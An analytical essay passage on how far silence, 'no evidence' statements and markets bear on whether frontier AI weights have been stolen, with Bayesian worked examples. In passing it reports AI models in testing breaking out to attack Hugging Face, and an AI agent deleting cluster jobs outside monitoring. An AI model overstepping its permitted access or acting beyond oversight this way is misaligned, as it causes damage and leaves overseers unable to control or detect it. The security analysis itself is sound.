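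Other tests need no planted mark. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes tests that can show from a model's output alone that the model derives from the owner's, but they need either a lot of text or the retraining of several models. *Stemma* (2026) also works through ordinary queries, though it assumes that whoever runs the suspect model isn't trying to evade the test.

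That assumption may not hold for a thief. Nasery and colleagues found that a hostile host with the weights could defeat most of ten recent query-based schemes almost completely while keeping the model useful. A test that catches careless copiers may therefore miss the thieves with the most to lose. If the host may be hostile, a negative result is only weak evidence that the model isn't a stolen copy.

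#### How much marks add

Suppose the owner has a chance a of getting to test the stolen copy, and the test then has a chance v of recognising it. The mark gives the owner a chance of a × v of discovering the theft. For a company that serves the model, a might be 60% and v 50%, which gives 30%. For a state that keeps the model private, a might be 2%, so even a perfect mark would give only a 2% chance. (These values are invented too.)

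Marks therefore make silence stronger evidence against theft by leakers and companies, but only slightly stronger evidence against theft by states. In the example with three hypotheses, a mark that exposed every theft by a criminal or leaker would lower the total probability of theft only from 21.3% to 20.5%.

### Whether the thief's progress would give it away

A valuable theft might be impossible to keep secret, because the thief's own AI would suddenly improve. If so, and if no rival's AI has improved suddenly without explanation, then nobody has stolen weights worth having.

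Some thieves might expose the theft by making sudden progress. Banerjee imagines a country that steals an unreleased model which speeds up AI research fivefold, and uses it to overtake its competitors. Such a gain would be hard to hide for long. But he doubts that weights alone teach a thief much about building the next model, since they reveal the architecture and little else. A state could also benefit from using the model for surveillance or weapons development without releasing better AI, and its progress might be visible only to its own officials.

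Fast progress has explanations other than stolen weights. A rival may have good researchers, build on open models, or have stolen algorithms without the weights. It may also have distilled a competitor's model. eSecurity Planet covers distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models.

As an invented example, suppose a rival has an 80% chance of fast progress if it stole a model and a 60% chance if it didn't. By Bayes' rule, seeing fast progress would raise a 30% probability of theft only to about 36%. Seeing slow progress would lower it to about 18%, because slow progress is half as likely after a theft. Slow progress is therefore stronger evidence here than fast progress, but only for thieves whose progress outsiders can see. If a state's public products would look the same with or without the theft, their slow progress is no evidence either way.

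A leap is even less suspicious when we are watching many rivals. If each of six companies has an independent 10% chance of making a surprising leap without any theft, there is a 47% chance that at least one will.

A product that closely matched an unreleased model would be better evidence of theft, because a rival can't distil a model it has no access to. Even then, the rival might have had access to the model without having its weights. Fortune (2026) covers a report that a group had been using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview without permission since its release, although Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies. Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of access through a supplier's systems. A security executive told Fortune that thousands of people at those companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable.

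Rapid progress alone is unlikely to confirm a theft, but a developer can use it to decide which models to test for marks. A positive result from a reliable test would be far stronger evidence than the progress that prompted the test.

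## How the weight of silence changes with time

Many thefts that come to light do so only after months or years. Silence about a model finished last month is therefore weaker evidence against theft than silence about one finished five years ago.

### How many thefts are still hidden after a given time

A simple model assumes that a share c of thefts never surface. The rest surface after a delay that averages μ years, and each has the same chance of surfacing in every month that it remains hidden. The chance that a theft of age t is still hidden is then

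c + (1 − c) exp(−t/μ)

This is the miss probability, m, for a theft that happened t years ago, so it goes into Bayes' rule as before. With illustrative values of c = 0.5 and μ = 2 years, about 89% of thefts are still hidden after six months and about 54% after five years.

m cannot fall below c, however long we wait. By the fifth year in this example, 92% of the thefts still hidden will never surface, so waiting longer tells us very little more. The table shows how far silence lowers a 30% prior for a theft of known age, with μ at two years.

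| Age of the theft | c = 0.1 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 25.6% | 27.6% | 29.5% |
| 2 years | 15.6% | 22.7% | 28.6% |
| 5 years | 6.9% | 18.8% | 28.0% |
| 10 years | 4.3% | 17.7% | 27.9% |
| Limit | 4.1% | 17.6% | 27.8% |

c hardly matters after six months, because few thefts of any kind would have surfaced by then, but after five years it matters more than anything else in the model. If c is about 0.1 for criminals and leakers and 0.9 for states, continued silence mostly rules out theft by criminals and leakers.

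The theft can also be more recent than the model. A thief could have taken a five-year-old model last week. If the theft was equally likely at any time in those five years, the average chance that it is still hidden is 68% instead of 54%, and silence lowers the 30% probability of theft only to about 23%. The true figure is probably in between, since thieves have more reason to take a model while it is new.

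An older model has also had more time to be stolen. At a constant rate of 0.2 thefts a year, the prior probability of at least one theft is 9.5% after six months and 63% after five years. Silence lowers the first figure to 9.0% and the second to just under 50%. Silence is much stronger evidence against theft for the older model, but that model is still far more likely to have been stolen.

### How long intrusions have stayed hidden

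The best statistics on delay are for dwell time, the time between an intruder's entry and the discovery of the intrusion. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the overall median rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025, when the median for both North Korean IT workers and spies was 122 days.

Much of the difference comes from what the intruders want. In 44% of ransomware cases, the attackers told the victim about the intrusion, which ended the dwell time. Mandiant attributes the rise in the overall median dwell time largely to the number of spies and North Korean workers among its cases, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that any particular kind of intruder has become harder to find.

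If the chance of discovery is constant, the mean delay is about 1.44 times the median. The 122-day median then implies a μ of 176 days, or roughly six months, much shorter than the two years in the example. With c still at 0.5, about 68% of thefts would be hidden after six months and 51% after two years. Silence would therefore become informative sooner than in the example, but waiting longer would also stop adding much information sooner.

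Some thefts and intrusions have lasted far longer than these medians.

| Case | Entry or first theft | Discovery | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI trade secrets at Google | 21 May 2022 | About 29 December 2023 | 19 months |
| SK Telecom | 6 August 2021 | April 2025 | 3 years 8 months |
| Bulgarian government | 2021 | August 2026 | About 5 years |
| W88 nuclear warhead | 1984–1988 (estimate) | 1995 | 7 to 11 years |

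The Google case, which Thiergart also cites, is the closest to a theft of weights. According to the indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (US Department of Justice, 2024), the engineer copied confidential text into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Google logged file transfers, but it didn't question him until December 2023, after detecting a new batch of uploads. He signed a statement that he had destroyed his copies. Three weeks later Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads.

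The last of these was almost eight months old by then, so a company that kept logs for only 90 days could not have found any of them this way. A jury convicted him in January 2026, as the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports.

SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, missed an early chance to find its intruders. When a server restarted abnormally in February 2022, staff checked only one of its six logs. A vice minister quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *SKT ordered to waive termination fees over data breach* (2025) said the other five could have revealed the intrusion. It went on for another three years.

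This case also shows that dwell time can differ greatly from the delay between a theft and its discovery. The intruders had been inside since 2021, but investigators dated the confirmed leak of customers' SIM data to April 2025, the month the breach came to light. Dwell time can also understate the delay, because it ends when the victim finds the intruder, and the victim may take much longer to work out what the intruder copied.

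In Bulgaria, intruders downloaded more than 130 gigabytes of government documents over five years. The Straits Times' *Bulgaria uncovers five-year cyberespionage operation* (2026) credits the discovery to a newly deployed national monitoring system, which detected suspicious activity in August. Without that system, the intrusion might never have surfaced. More thorough monitoring can therefore lower c, which waiting alone can't do.

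The evidence on the W88, then the newest American nuclear warhead, is less certain. American intelligence agencies estimated that China obtained design information on the warhead between 1984 and 1988, according to the Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective*. The Congressional Research Service's *China* (2000) still called the acquisition "suspected" and said the first indications that prompted official action came in 1995.

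According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a Chinese volunteer gave the CIA a pile of documents, one of which contained W88 design information. The CIA later came to believe that the volunteer worked for Chinese intelligence and that China had revealed its knowledge on purpose. If so, the theft might have stayed hidden indefinitely if China had chosen to say nothing.

### What the recorded delays leave out

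Dwell-time statistics and tables like the one above include only thefts that have surfaced, because a delay can't be measured until it ends. They therefore contain no information about c.

In one hypothetical industry, thieves steal 100 models, and all 100 thefts surface after an average of two years. In another, thieves steal 1,000 models, and only 100 of the thefts surface, with the same delays. The known thefts are identical, but c, the share of thefts that never surface, is zero in the first industry and 0.9 in the second. After five years of silence about a suspected theft, a 30% prior probability that it happened should fall to about 3% in the first industry but only to about 28% in the second.

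The record can also make μ look too short, because the slowest cases are still missing from it. If thieves had stolen 100 models exactly three years ago, with c = 0 and μ = 2 years, about 78 of the thefts would have surfaced by now. Their average delay would be 1.1 years, a little over half the true mean.

SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that investigators from the security company Sygnia traced one intrusion back to 2016, almost a decade before its discovery. AI models that cost tens of millions of dollars to train are only a few years old, so the theft of one could not yet have gone undetected for that long.

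Evidence about c must come from cases where someone knows about every theft, such as when the thefts are planted, or from reasoning about the thief. In terms of the earlier inputs, c is the value of (1 − d)(1 − r) after detection and exposure have had as much time as they need. For the public, c also includes detected thefts that nobody ever discloses.

### Whether the US would know within a month

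Dean expects a much shorter delay before detection, and thinks the US government would learn of the Chinese theft in the AI 2027 scenario within a month.

In the example with c = 0.5 and μ = 2 years, only 2% of thefts surface within a month. Even if every theft eventually surfaced, as quickly as the espionage cases in Mandiant's data, only about 16% would surface within a month. For the government to have a 90% chance of learning of a theft within a month, c could be at most 10%, and even with c at zero, the mean delay would have to be about 13 days.

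That could happen, but an alarm would have to detect the outgoing data, and the developer would have to recognise it as a theft and tell the government, all within a few weeks. This is more plausible if developers have restricted outgoing traffic by then, as Dean expects.

American intelligence could also learn of the theft from inside China, but it would need a source or an intercept close enough to the operation to reveal it within weeks. In the scenario, China starts to unify its AI companies into a single national project around mid-2026, which would give American spies an obvious target. But any human source would need to be in place before the theft, since recruiting one afterwards would probably take more than a month.

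China's own AI progress seems unlikely to reveal the theft so quickly, because officials might see the progress and still disagree about its cause. During the W88 affair, Chinese nuclear tests between 1992 and 1996 started a debate in the American government about whether the new warheads used stolen designs, according to the US House Select Committee's *PRC Theft of U.S. Nuclear Warhead Design Information* (1999).

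The leak of the W88 warhead design is an imperfect precedent, because terabytes leaving a data centre should be easier to notice and the American government is already watching for AI espionage. A theft from a closely guarded developer could be detected within a month, but the known cases don't support assuming this in general.

If the government has a 90% chance of learning of a theft within a month and has heard of none after a month, a 30% prior probability of theft should fall to about 4%. A newspaper reader can't make the same update, because the government might keep what it learns secret.

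### Monitoring that starts after the theft

Developers are improving their security, which should make silence about future thefts more informative. This helps much less with past thefts, because new monitoring cannot recover logs that nobody kept.

Investigators inspected all 42,605 of SK Telecom's servers but could not recreate the missing firewall logs. The logs started on 3 December 2024, two and a half years after the intruders installed malware in June 2022 (The Korea Times, 2025). Nobody can say whether more data leaked between those dates. South Korea's privacy regulator also could not establish what had happened on 38 infected servers at KT, another phone company, because the relevant network logs were unavailable (PIPC, 2026).

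Logs also expire. In the backdoor intrusions that lasted 393 days on average, Mandiant often found that the evidence of how the intruders first got in was gone. Assuming that a hidden theft is equally likely to be discovered every month therefore probably overestimates the chance of discovering an old one.

New monitoring can catch an intruder who is still active, as it did in Bulgaria, but it is unlikely to catch one who copied the weights and left before it was running. Suppose the prior probability of theft is 30%, split evenly between thefts before and after a developer upgraded its monitoring. If the earlier thefts have an 80% chance of going undetected and the later ones a 10% chance, finding no evidence of theft lowers the total to about 16%. Using 10% for both periods would give 4%. Almost nine tenths of the 16% comes from thefts before the upgrade.

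### Why the newest model benefits least

A developer that releases several models a year never observes a long silence about its best one. Suppose it releases a new model every four months, each better than the last. With c = 0.5 and μ = 2 years again, even a theft on the day of a model's release would have a 92% chance of still being hidden when the next model came out. While a model is the developer's most valuable, silence can therefore lower a 30% probability of theft only to about 28%.

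Five years after a possible theft, silence is stronger evidence that it didn't happen, but by then the developer has released 15 newer models. A thief needs far less time than that. If Chinese AI is at most ten months behind American AI, a stolen model might be worth having for about ten months. A ten-month-old theft would have an 83% chance of still being hidden.

The weights also exist before the release date, and a thief may want them most then. A theft from before the release has had a few more months to surface, so silence is slightly stronger evidence that it didn't happen. But attackers also had those extra months to steal the model.

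A long silence about older models helps a little, because the same intruder might have taken several. Suppose half of the 30% is the chance that an intruder has been copying each new model for five years, and that discovering any one of those thefts would expose the rest. Such an intruder would have a 54% chance of still being hidden. If the other half is the chance of theft by someone who arrived with the latest release, silence lowers the total to 24% instead of 28%. The extra reduction comes entirely from the long-standing intruder becoming less likely. Silence about older models gives the developer no such reassurance about an employee who joined last month or a software flaw that attackers have only just found.

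## What a public statement of "no evidence" is worth

After a break-in, companies often announce that they have found no evidence that the intruders reached a valuable asset. The public usually learns more from such a statement than from silence, but how much more depends on how the company searched and what it would have said if it had found something.

### Four situations behind the same words

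Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its first notice about the intrusion by OpenAI's models, makes claims of three strengths in one paragraph. The company said the software packages it publishes were "verified clean". It had found "no evidence of tampering" with the public models and datasets on its site. It was still assessing whether the intruder had reached customers' data, though a hurried reader might remember the whole paragraph as "no evidence of harm".

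A developer that reports no evidence of stolen weights could likewise be in any of four situations. The ratios in this table are invented, on the assumption that the developer reports honestly and the thief does nothing to expose the theft.

| Situation | How likely the statement is after a theft | Likelihood ratio | A 30% probability becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody looked | As likely as without one | 1 | 30% |
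| The company looked and found nothing | Somewhat less likely | 0.7 | 23% |
| The company looked where a theft would have left traces | Much less likely | 0.2 | 8% |
| Outside investigators also looked there | Less likely still | 0.1 | 4% |

A company can truthfully say that it has no evidence of theft if it never looked, if it searched a few employees' laptops and found nothing, or if it went through complete records of all traffic leaving the servers that hold the weights and found nothing. Companies rarely specify in press statements which of these is true.

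"No evidence" may be the most that a developer can honestly say about a possible theft of weights, because it usually has no copy of what the thief took. The cautious wording is therefore not a bad sign in itself. OpenAI could be more definite after hackers copied a dataset from Mixpanel, one of its analytics suppliers, in November 2025. It said that the incident had exposed no chats, passwords or payment details, and it could rule these out partly because Mixpanel had given it the affected dataset.

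Some statements also depend on what other companies found. After reports of an incident at the software company RapidFort, Knox Systems concluded that there was no evidence of any effect on its customers. It said it based this conclusion on its own review, its discussions with RapidFort and the information it had received. Disclosing this helps readers see that part of the assurance is only as reliable as RapidFort's own investigation.

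A statement of "no evidence" also covers only what had happened by the time of the search. Reuters' *OpenAI says no user data breached after security issue with open-source library* (2026) reports an attack in May that affected two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had compromised its intellectual property, which presumably includes its weights, but they did take some credentials from its code repositories. Stolen credentials can open other systems after the search, until the company replaces them.

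Outside investigators may notice what the company missed, and they have less reason to play it down. But the company usually decides what they examine. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July in the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI's own report goes back to late May, when an internal team saw models in testing reach the open internet.

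If outsiders would find 90% of thefts in the period they examine, but only a quarter of possible thefts fall in that period, they would find about 23% of all possible thefts. A failure to find anything would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.78, making it weaker evidence than the company's own unspecific search in the table.

### Good news that arrives with bad news

Most statements of "no evidence" follow a break-in, which is itself evidence that the weights may have been stolen. To illustrate, suppose a reader thinks there is a 1% chance that a developer's weights were stolen this month. The developer then announces that intruders got into its network, and the reader raises the estimate to 20%. The developer adds that it has found no evidence that the intruders took the weights. If its search would have caught half of such thefts, the probability falls to 11%, which is still eleven times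 what it was before the break-in was announced.

### Denials and refusals

Outsiders can learn more by asking a developer directly than by waiting for news. In this invented example, the prior probability of theft is 30%, and the developer detects 80% of thefts. If it has found nothing, it says so 80% of the time and otherwise declines to comment. If it has found a theft, it admits the theft 50% of the time, declines to comment 40% of the time, and falsely denies the theft 10% of the time.

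A denial then lowers the probability of theft to 11%, while a refusal to comment raises it to 44%. Someone who knows only that the developer has not confirmed a theft should put the probability at about 20%. Silence is more suspicious than a denial because a company that knows of a theft will find it easier to say nothing than to risk lawsuits by lying. Two thirds of the wrong denials here are sincere and come from developers that did not detect the theft.

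A refusal to answer is a bad sign only if developers that have found nothing usually answer. If a developer has a policy of declining every question about security, its refusal is not evidence either way, and the probability stays at 30%. Developers that want credit for having found nothing should therefore answer the question routinely, before anyone has a reason to ask.

### What Fireworks said, and when

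The Fireworks AI breach shows how quickly a statement of "no evidence" can become out of date. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) is the main source here for the two notices about the breach.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks discovers that someone is misusing its internal credentials |
| 7 October | Someone uses compromised credentials to read data belonging to Uber, a customer |
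| 9 October | The first notice reports no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or training data |
| 23–24 October | Intruders get into a cloud provider and through it into Fireworks's development machines |
| 9 November | The updated notice lists incomplete model weights from a limited set of accounts |

The first notice could have been right, because a second intrusion took place between the two notices and may have been the one that reached the weights.

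The best evidence ties the weights to the earlier intrusion. A Bloomberg story in Claims Journal reports that Fireworks's investigation of the early October breach found that it affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". David's summary of the updated notice also mentions the weights before describing the second intrusion. 杨 lists the weights without tying them to either intrusion, and Greig lists the AI-related data only after describing both.

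Even so, the first notice may have accurately reported what Fireworks had found in three days. The intruder may also have reached the weights after 9 October. The access to Uber's data came a day after Fireworks had started to contain the breach, so containment was not immediate. Readers would have been wrong to take "no evidence of access" to mean "no access". If a three-day search had a 30% chance of finding access that had occurred, the notice should have only slightly lowered their estimate of the probability of access, as in the second row of the earlier table.

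Claims Journal reported that Fireworks was already working with a cybersecurity firm when it disclosed the first incident. Hiring investigators did not mean that Fireworks had their results, though readers might have taken it as outside confirmation of the company's findings. The finding about the weights came a month later.

Notion, a Fireworks customer, had to revise its own assessment within a week. *Fireworks AI incident* (Notion, 2026) describes how Fireworks told Notion on 2 November that intruders had accessed a small set of its data. Notion checked the set and found synthetic test data but no customer data. Four days later Fireworks warned that customer data might be involved. The final set, which Fireworks confirmed on 8 November, included transcripts of customers' chats with Notion's AI. Notion may have read the first set correctly, but it didn't have all the data yet.

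Since nobody has named the customers whose weights these were, the case is better evidence about early statements than about thefts from frontier developers.

### Why revised statements don't give an error rate

Older breaches followed a similar course. In August 2022 the password manager LastPass said it had seen no evidence that an intruder had reached customers' data or their encrypted password vaults. In December it announced that an intruder had used information stolen in August to copy a backup of the vaults. That was a later intrusion, so the August statement may have been true when LastPass made it. In November 2023 Okta, which manages logins for other companies, said that hackers had accessed files belonging to 134 customers. Later that month it said they had also taken the names and email addresses of nearly everyone who used its customer support system.

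Cases in which a company later revised a statement of "no evidence" can't show that such statements are usually wrong, because they leave out the statements that nobody revised. Some of those were right, and others were wrong but nobody found out. If companies issue 1,000 statements and revise ten, a collection of revised statements will contain ten cases whether 30 of the 1,000 were wrong or 300 were.

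A better study would collect every such statement made in one year and follow them for several years. Even this would give only a minimum error rate, since some errors would stay hidden.

Revisions are also partly a sign of honesty. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* argues that changing claims silently would be a failure of public reporting, but that dated corrections are not. Vercel (2026), which hosts websites, kept a dated log of changes to its notice about an April breach. It updated its findings several times in the first week but did not close the incident until 16 October, almost six months after the first entry. A statement of "no evidence" made after an investigation has closed deserves more weight than one made in its first few days.

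### Whether a detected theft would become public

An honest statement helps only if the developer makes one. The chance q that a detected theft becomes public depends on what the developer and the government would gain by keeping it secret, and on whether the law or a leak would stop them.

#### An intrusion that OpenAI kept private

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that executives had told the staff and the board in April 2023 but not the public. According to the newspaper, they saw no need for an announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also didn't tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was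 a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

This incident shows that a frontier developer can detect an intrusion and keep it private for more than a year, even when the whole staff knows. It was not a theft of weights, which executives might have treated differently. The incident also shows that q depends on time, because the press had not reported it three months after the staff meeting but had by fifteen months.

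The public knows about this case only because somebody talked, so counting known cases can't give us q either.

#### Reasons for secrecy

A developer might fear that news of a theft would drive away customers and investors or show other attackers that its defences are weak. It might also want to watch an intruder who doesn't know they have been noticed. A government that learned of the theft from a spy or an intercepted message would have to protect its source, and might ask the developer to keep quiet too. RAND's experts spoke of state attacks that never became public, which is some reason to expect a low q for thefts by states.

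After the Hugging Face incident, other companies disclosed hacks. A commentator in the newsletter Interconnects AI thought more incidents had probably happened that nobody had found or reported. This is a guess, but it fits the RAND testimony.

In July 2026, OpenAI publicly took responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face, though *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that it may have had no legal duty to do so. This is evidence that developers sometimes disclose incidents even when they may not have to. But Hugging Face had announced the intrusion five days earlier, so OpenAI could not have kept the incident itself secret. A developer that lost only its own weights would have no outside victim to announce the theft.

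#### What the rules require

Many breach laws exist to protect personal data. Uber filed notices with state attorneys general in the Fireworks case, where the intruder had read drivers' licence data. A theft of model weights alone might not trigger a duty to notify anyone.

California's SB 53 requires frontier AI developers to report "critical safety incidents". These include unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and their exfiltration (copying them out), but only if death or bodily injury results, so a theft that hurt nobody would not count. Arnold and Llerena explain that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition, in which three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. They want the laws to cover model theft even without harm. They also point out that a report needs to contain little more than the date and a short summary, and that some state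 laws restrict what officials may do with the information they collect.

Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to report serious incidents, including the exfiltration of weights, which they should report within five days. The reports go to the authorities, though, so the public could still hear nothing about a theft. The rules may also miss some of the most valuable models. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of that attack, which OpenAI had not released.

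US securities rules require companies that file reports with the securities regulator to publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The rule doesn't mention weights, but the loss of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars could well be material. However, the company initially makes that judgement itself, and the attorney general can allow a delay if disclosure would endanger national security or public safety, which could plausibly apply to a theft by a foreign state. Private companies that don't file these reports have no duty under this rule.

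#### A rough value for q

None of this measures the chance that a theft becomes public within two years. For thefts by criminals, 50% seems a reasonable guess, because police, customers or the criminals themselves may reveal the theft. For thefts by states, 20% seems reasonable, but anything from 5% to 50% is defensible. The low end follows RAND's experts, and the high end assumes that AI companies have more talkative employees and more journalists watching them than most targets of espionage do.

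The wide range for states matters little if developers detect few state thefts. If the prior probability of a state theft is 20% and the developer would detect 15% of such thefts, public silence leaves the probability between 18.8% and 19.9%, depending on q. If the developer would detect 90%, silence leaves it between 12% and 19%.

### What prediction markets price

Prediction markets offer a single figure from people who have an incentive to be right, but they may not avoid these difficulties. Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of …* covers only an announcement before 2027. Its price was 41% around May 2026.

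The market pays out only if Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses a cyberattack and believes that the attackers stole the weights of a proprietary model. One trader calls this a "triple hurdle", since thieves have to succeed, they have to take weights, and the company has to announce it. Someone also has to notice the theft before the company can announce it. A government announcement alone would not count, nor would a theft from any other developer. It is unclear whether an employee walking out with the files would count as a cyberattack.

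The price is therefore for theft, detection and disclosure together. Even so, 41% looks too high. In the earlier example with five tiers of attackers, the developer detected 24% of thefts. If half of those became public, 12% of thefts would lead to an announcement. For the chance of at least one announcement to be 41%, the expected number of thefts, n, would have to satisfy

1 − exp(−0.12n) = 0.41

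which gives an n of about 4.4. The four labs would have to have suffered more than four thefts between them, with the announcement of any that surfaced still to come in the remaining seven months. (This leaves out thefts that the thief exposes, which would lower the number somewhat.)

The traders might have believed that detection and disclosure are much more likely than in this example. A simpler explanation is that the price was a poor estimate. Manifold uses play money, only 36 people had traded, and two traders who bet against an announcement gave estimates of 18% and 25%. If the market ends without a payout, the traders will have learned only that no announcement came, and weights may still have been stolen.

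*Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights*, which runs until 2030, also requires a government or another recognised source to name the culprit. Under its rules, a copy of an unfinished model counts if training was at least 70% complete. The "incomplete" weights at Fireworks might or might not have qualified, even if they had belonged to a frontier developer.

A forecast about a single, closely studied incident is easier to interpret. Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July …* asks whether the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face also copied out any of OpenAI's weights. In September, 14 forecasters put the chance of confirmation at 7%. If such a theft had a 50% chance of being confirmed in time, that forecast would imply a 14% probability that it happened. If the chance of confirmation were only 10%, it would imply 70%. The 14%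 estimate is much more plausible, because OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside researchers had all examined the models' activity in detail. For a quiet theft that nobody is investigating, a low forecast of confirmation would be compatible with almost any probability of theft.

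## A worked estimate and which inputs decide it

This example estimates the probability that someone has stolen a complete, usable copy of one of a hypothetical frontier developer's models in the past two years. Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft. Three newspaper readers disagree about the prior probability, π, and the miss probability, m, which here is the chance that a theft would have stayed out of public view. Their figures are illustrative, and Bayes' rule gives the last column.

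| Reader | π | m | Probability of theft after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident in the developer's security | 5% | 0.3 | 1.6% |
| Middle | 30% | 0.8 | 26% |
| Worried about determined states | 70% | 0.95 | 69% |

Silence removes more than two thirds of the confident reader's suspicion and almost none of the worried reader's.

### The confident reader

A π of 5% would follow from one serious attempt every two years with a 5% chance of success. Developers' published accounts of their security give this some support. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's security standard, which aims to stop criminal hackers, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's report, lists ten controls on the weights. They include two-person approval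 for access and limits on outgoing bandwidth, which Dean had called the main challenge in reaching security level 3.

But Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls. Its standard also excludes sophisticated insiders and states with new attack methods, and Anthropic says no frontier developer can yet stop them. A reader who is confident that no weights were stolen must therefore believe that capable states rarely try, and a list of controls is not evidence of that.

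The value of 0.3 for m is harder to defend. It would hold if, for example, the developer detected 80% of thefts, three quarters of the detected thefts became public, and a quarter of thieves exposed themselves. Recent incidents at leading developers make the 80% look optimistic. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before its models broke into Hugging Face, including an alert from a monitoring tool on 27 June.

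An AI agent at Anthropic deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. The company's monitoring didn't cover the agent, and staff found out only because the jobs were gone, a kind of damage that copying weights would not cause.

Anthropic also ran its contractors' traffic for eleven months without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the company's conclusion that there is an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". None of these failures involved theft of weights, and developers may watch their weights more closely than their test environments. But the failures still make it hard to assume that a leading developer would notice four out of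 five thefts.

The thefts would also have to surface quickly. Even if only a fifth stayed hidden forever, the rest would have to surface after about three months on average for m to be 0.3 over a two-year window. If they took two years on average, m would be 0.71 and the confident reader's final estimate would be 3.6%.

Some people in this camp may expect a thief to release a model that resembles the stolen one. Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI told The Washington Times (2024) about a lab security official who reportedly wasn't worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the lab's work. Harris heard this from an insider who was relaying someone else's conversation, so it is weak evidence of what labs believe. The official's reasoning also fails for any state that uses a stolen model privately.

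None of this weakens the confident reader's conclusion much, though. Even if every theft stayed silent, the probability would only go back up to 5%, so anyone who wants to change this reader's mind has to challenge their value of π.

### The middle reader

These figures are close to those in the earlier example with five tiers of attackers, where π was 33% and the developer detected 24% of thefts. If half of detected thefts become public and 9% of thieves expose themselves, m is 0.8.

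The attack rates in that example were invented, so the middle reader's estimate is no better supported than the other two, even though it falls between them. States may prefer distillation, which would make 30% too high. It could also be too low if it counts only attempts aimed at weights. The criminals who broke into Fireworks wanted access to AI models that they could resell, according to 杨, but they reached unfinished weights anyway.

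### The worried reader

Three serious attempts a year, each with a 20% chance of success, give a π of 70%. Lohn (2026), in testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, gives reasons why China might try. Anthropic had not made its Mythos model generally available, so China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. Stealing AI technology would also help Chinese industry and weaken American companies' market position.

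Anthropic adds that the incentive to steal weights rises as developers block other ways of extracting a model's abilities. Its new defences against distillation clearly reduced how much copiers gained on coding and hacking tests, but it calls them "not yet highly robust".

The m of 0.95 follows if the developer detects 15% of thefts, a fifth of those detections become public, and 2% of thieves expose themselves. All three figures are in line with the earlier ones for states. Banerjee's argument that a thief couldn't profit from serving a stolen model publicly supports the 2% figure. RAND writes that most advanced, persistent intruders go undiscovered for years.

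The number of attempts is the weak point, because a motive to steal weights doesn't show that anyone has tried. Lohn also lists algorithms, know-how, chips and the companies' backlog of undisclosed software flaws as worth stealing, and a spy who got in might take those instead of the weights. His point about Mythos has also weakened since April. Anthropic has released Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5 but more safeguards, so China can now learn a good deal by using it.

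The worried reader also needs m to be high. If five developers each faced this risk, we would expect about six thefts in two years. With m at 0.95, there is a 74% chance that none would have become public. With m at 0.7, that chance is only 16%, and the worried reader would have trouble explaining why nobody has confirmed one.

### Which input matters most

Log-odds make it possible to compare the effects of π and m directly. They are the natural logarithm of the odds, so even odds are 0, and each added unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Bayes' rule then becomes an addition:

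log-odds after silence = ln(π/(1 − π)) + ln(m)

| Reader | From π | From m | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | −2.94 | −1.20 | −4.15 |
| Middle | −0.85 | −0.22 | −1.07 |
| Worried | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.80 |

Moving π from 5% to 70% shifts the result by 3.8 units, which multiplies the odds of theft by 44, while moving m from 0.5 to 0.95 shifts it by 0.6 units, which nearly doubles the odds. The prior accounts for about three quarters of the 4.9-unit gap between the confident and worried readers, and about nine tenths of the gap between the middle and worried readers.

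If the worried reader accepted the confident reader's m of 0.3, their probability of theft would fall from 69% to 41%, still far above the confident reader's 1.6%. If the confident reader accepted an m of 0.95, their probability would rise only to 4.8%. People who disagree about whether theft has happened are therefore mostly disagreeing about how likely it was before considering the absence of evidence.

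Silence also gives us no reason to favor one reader's prior over the other's, because both readers considered it equally likely. The chance of silence is 1 − π + πm, which is 96.5% for both. The confident reader expected silence because theft seemed unlikely, and the worried reader expected it because a theft would probably stay hidden.

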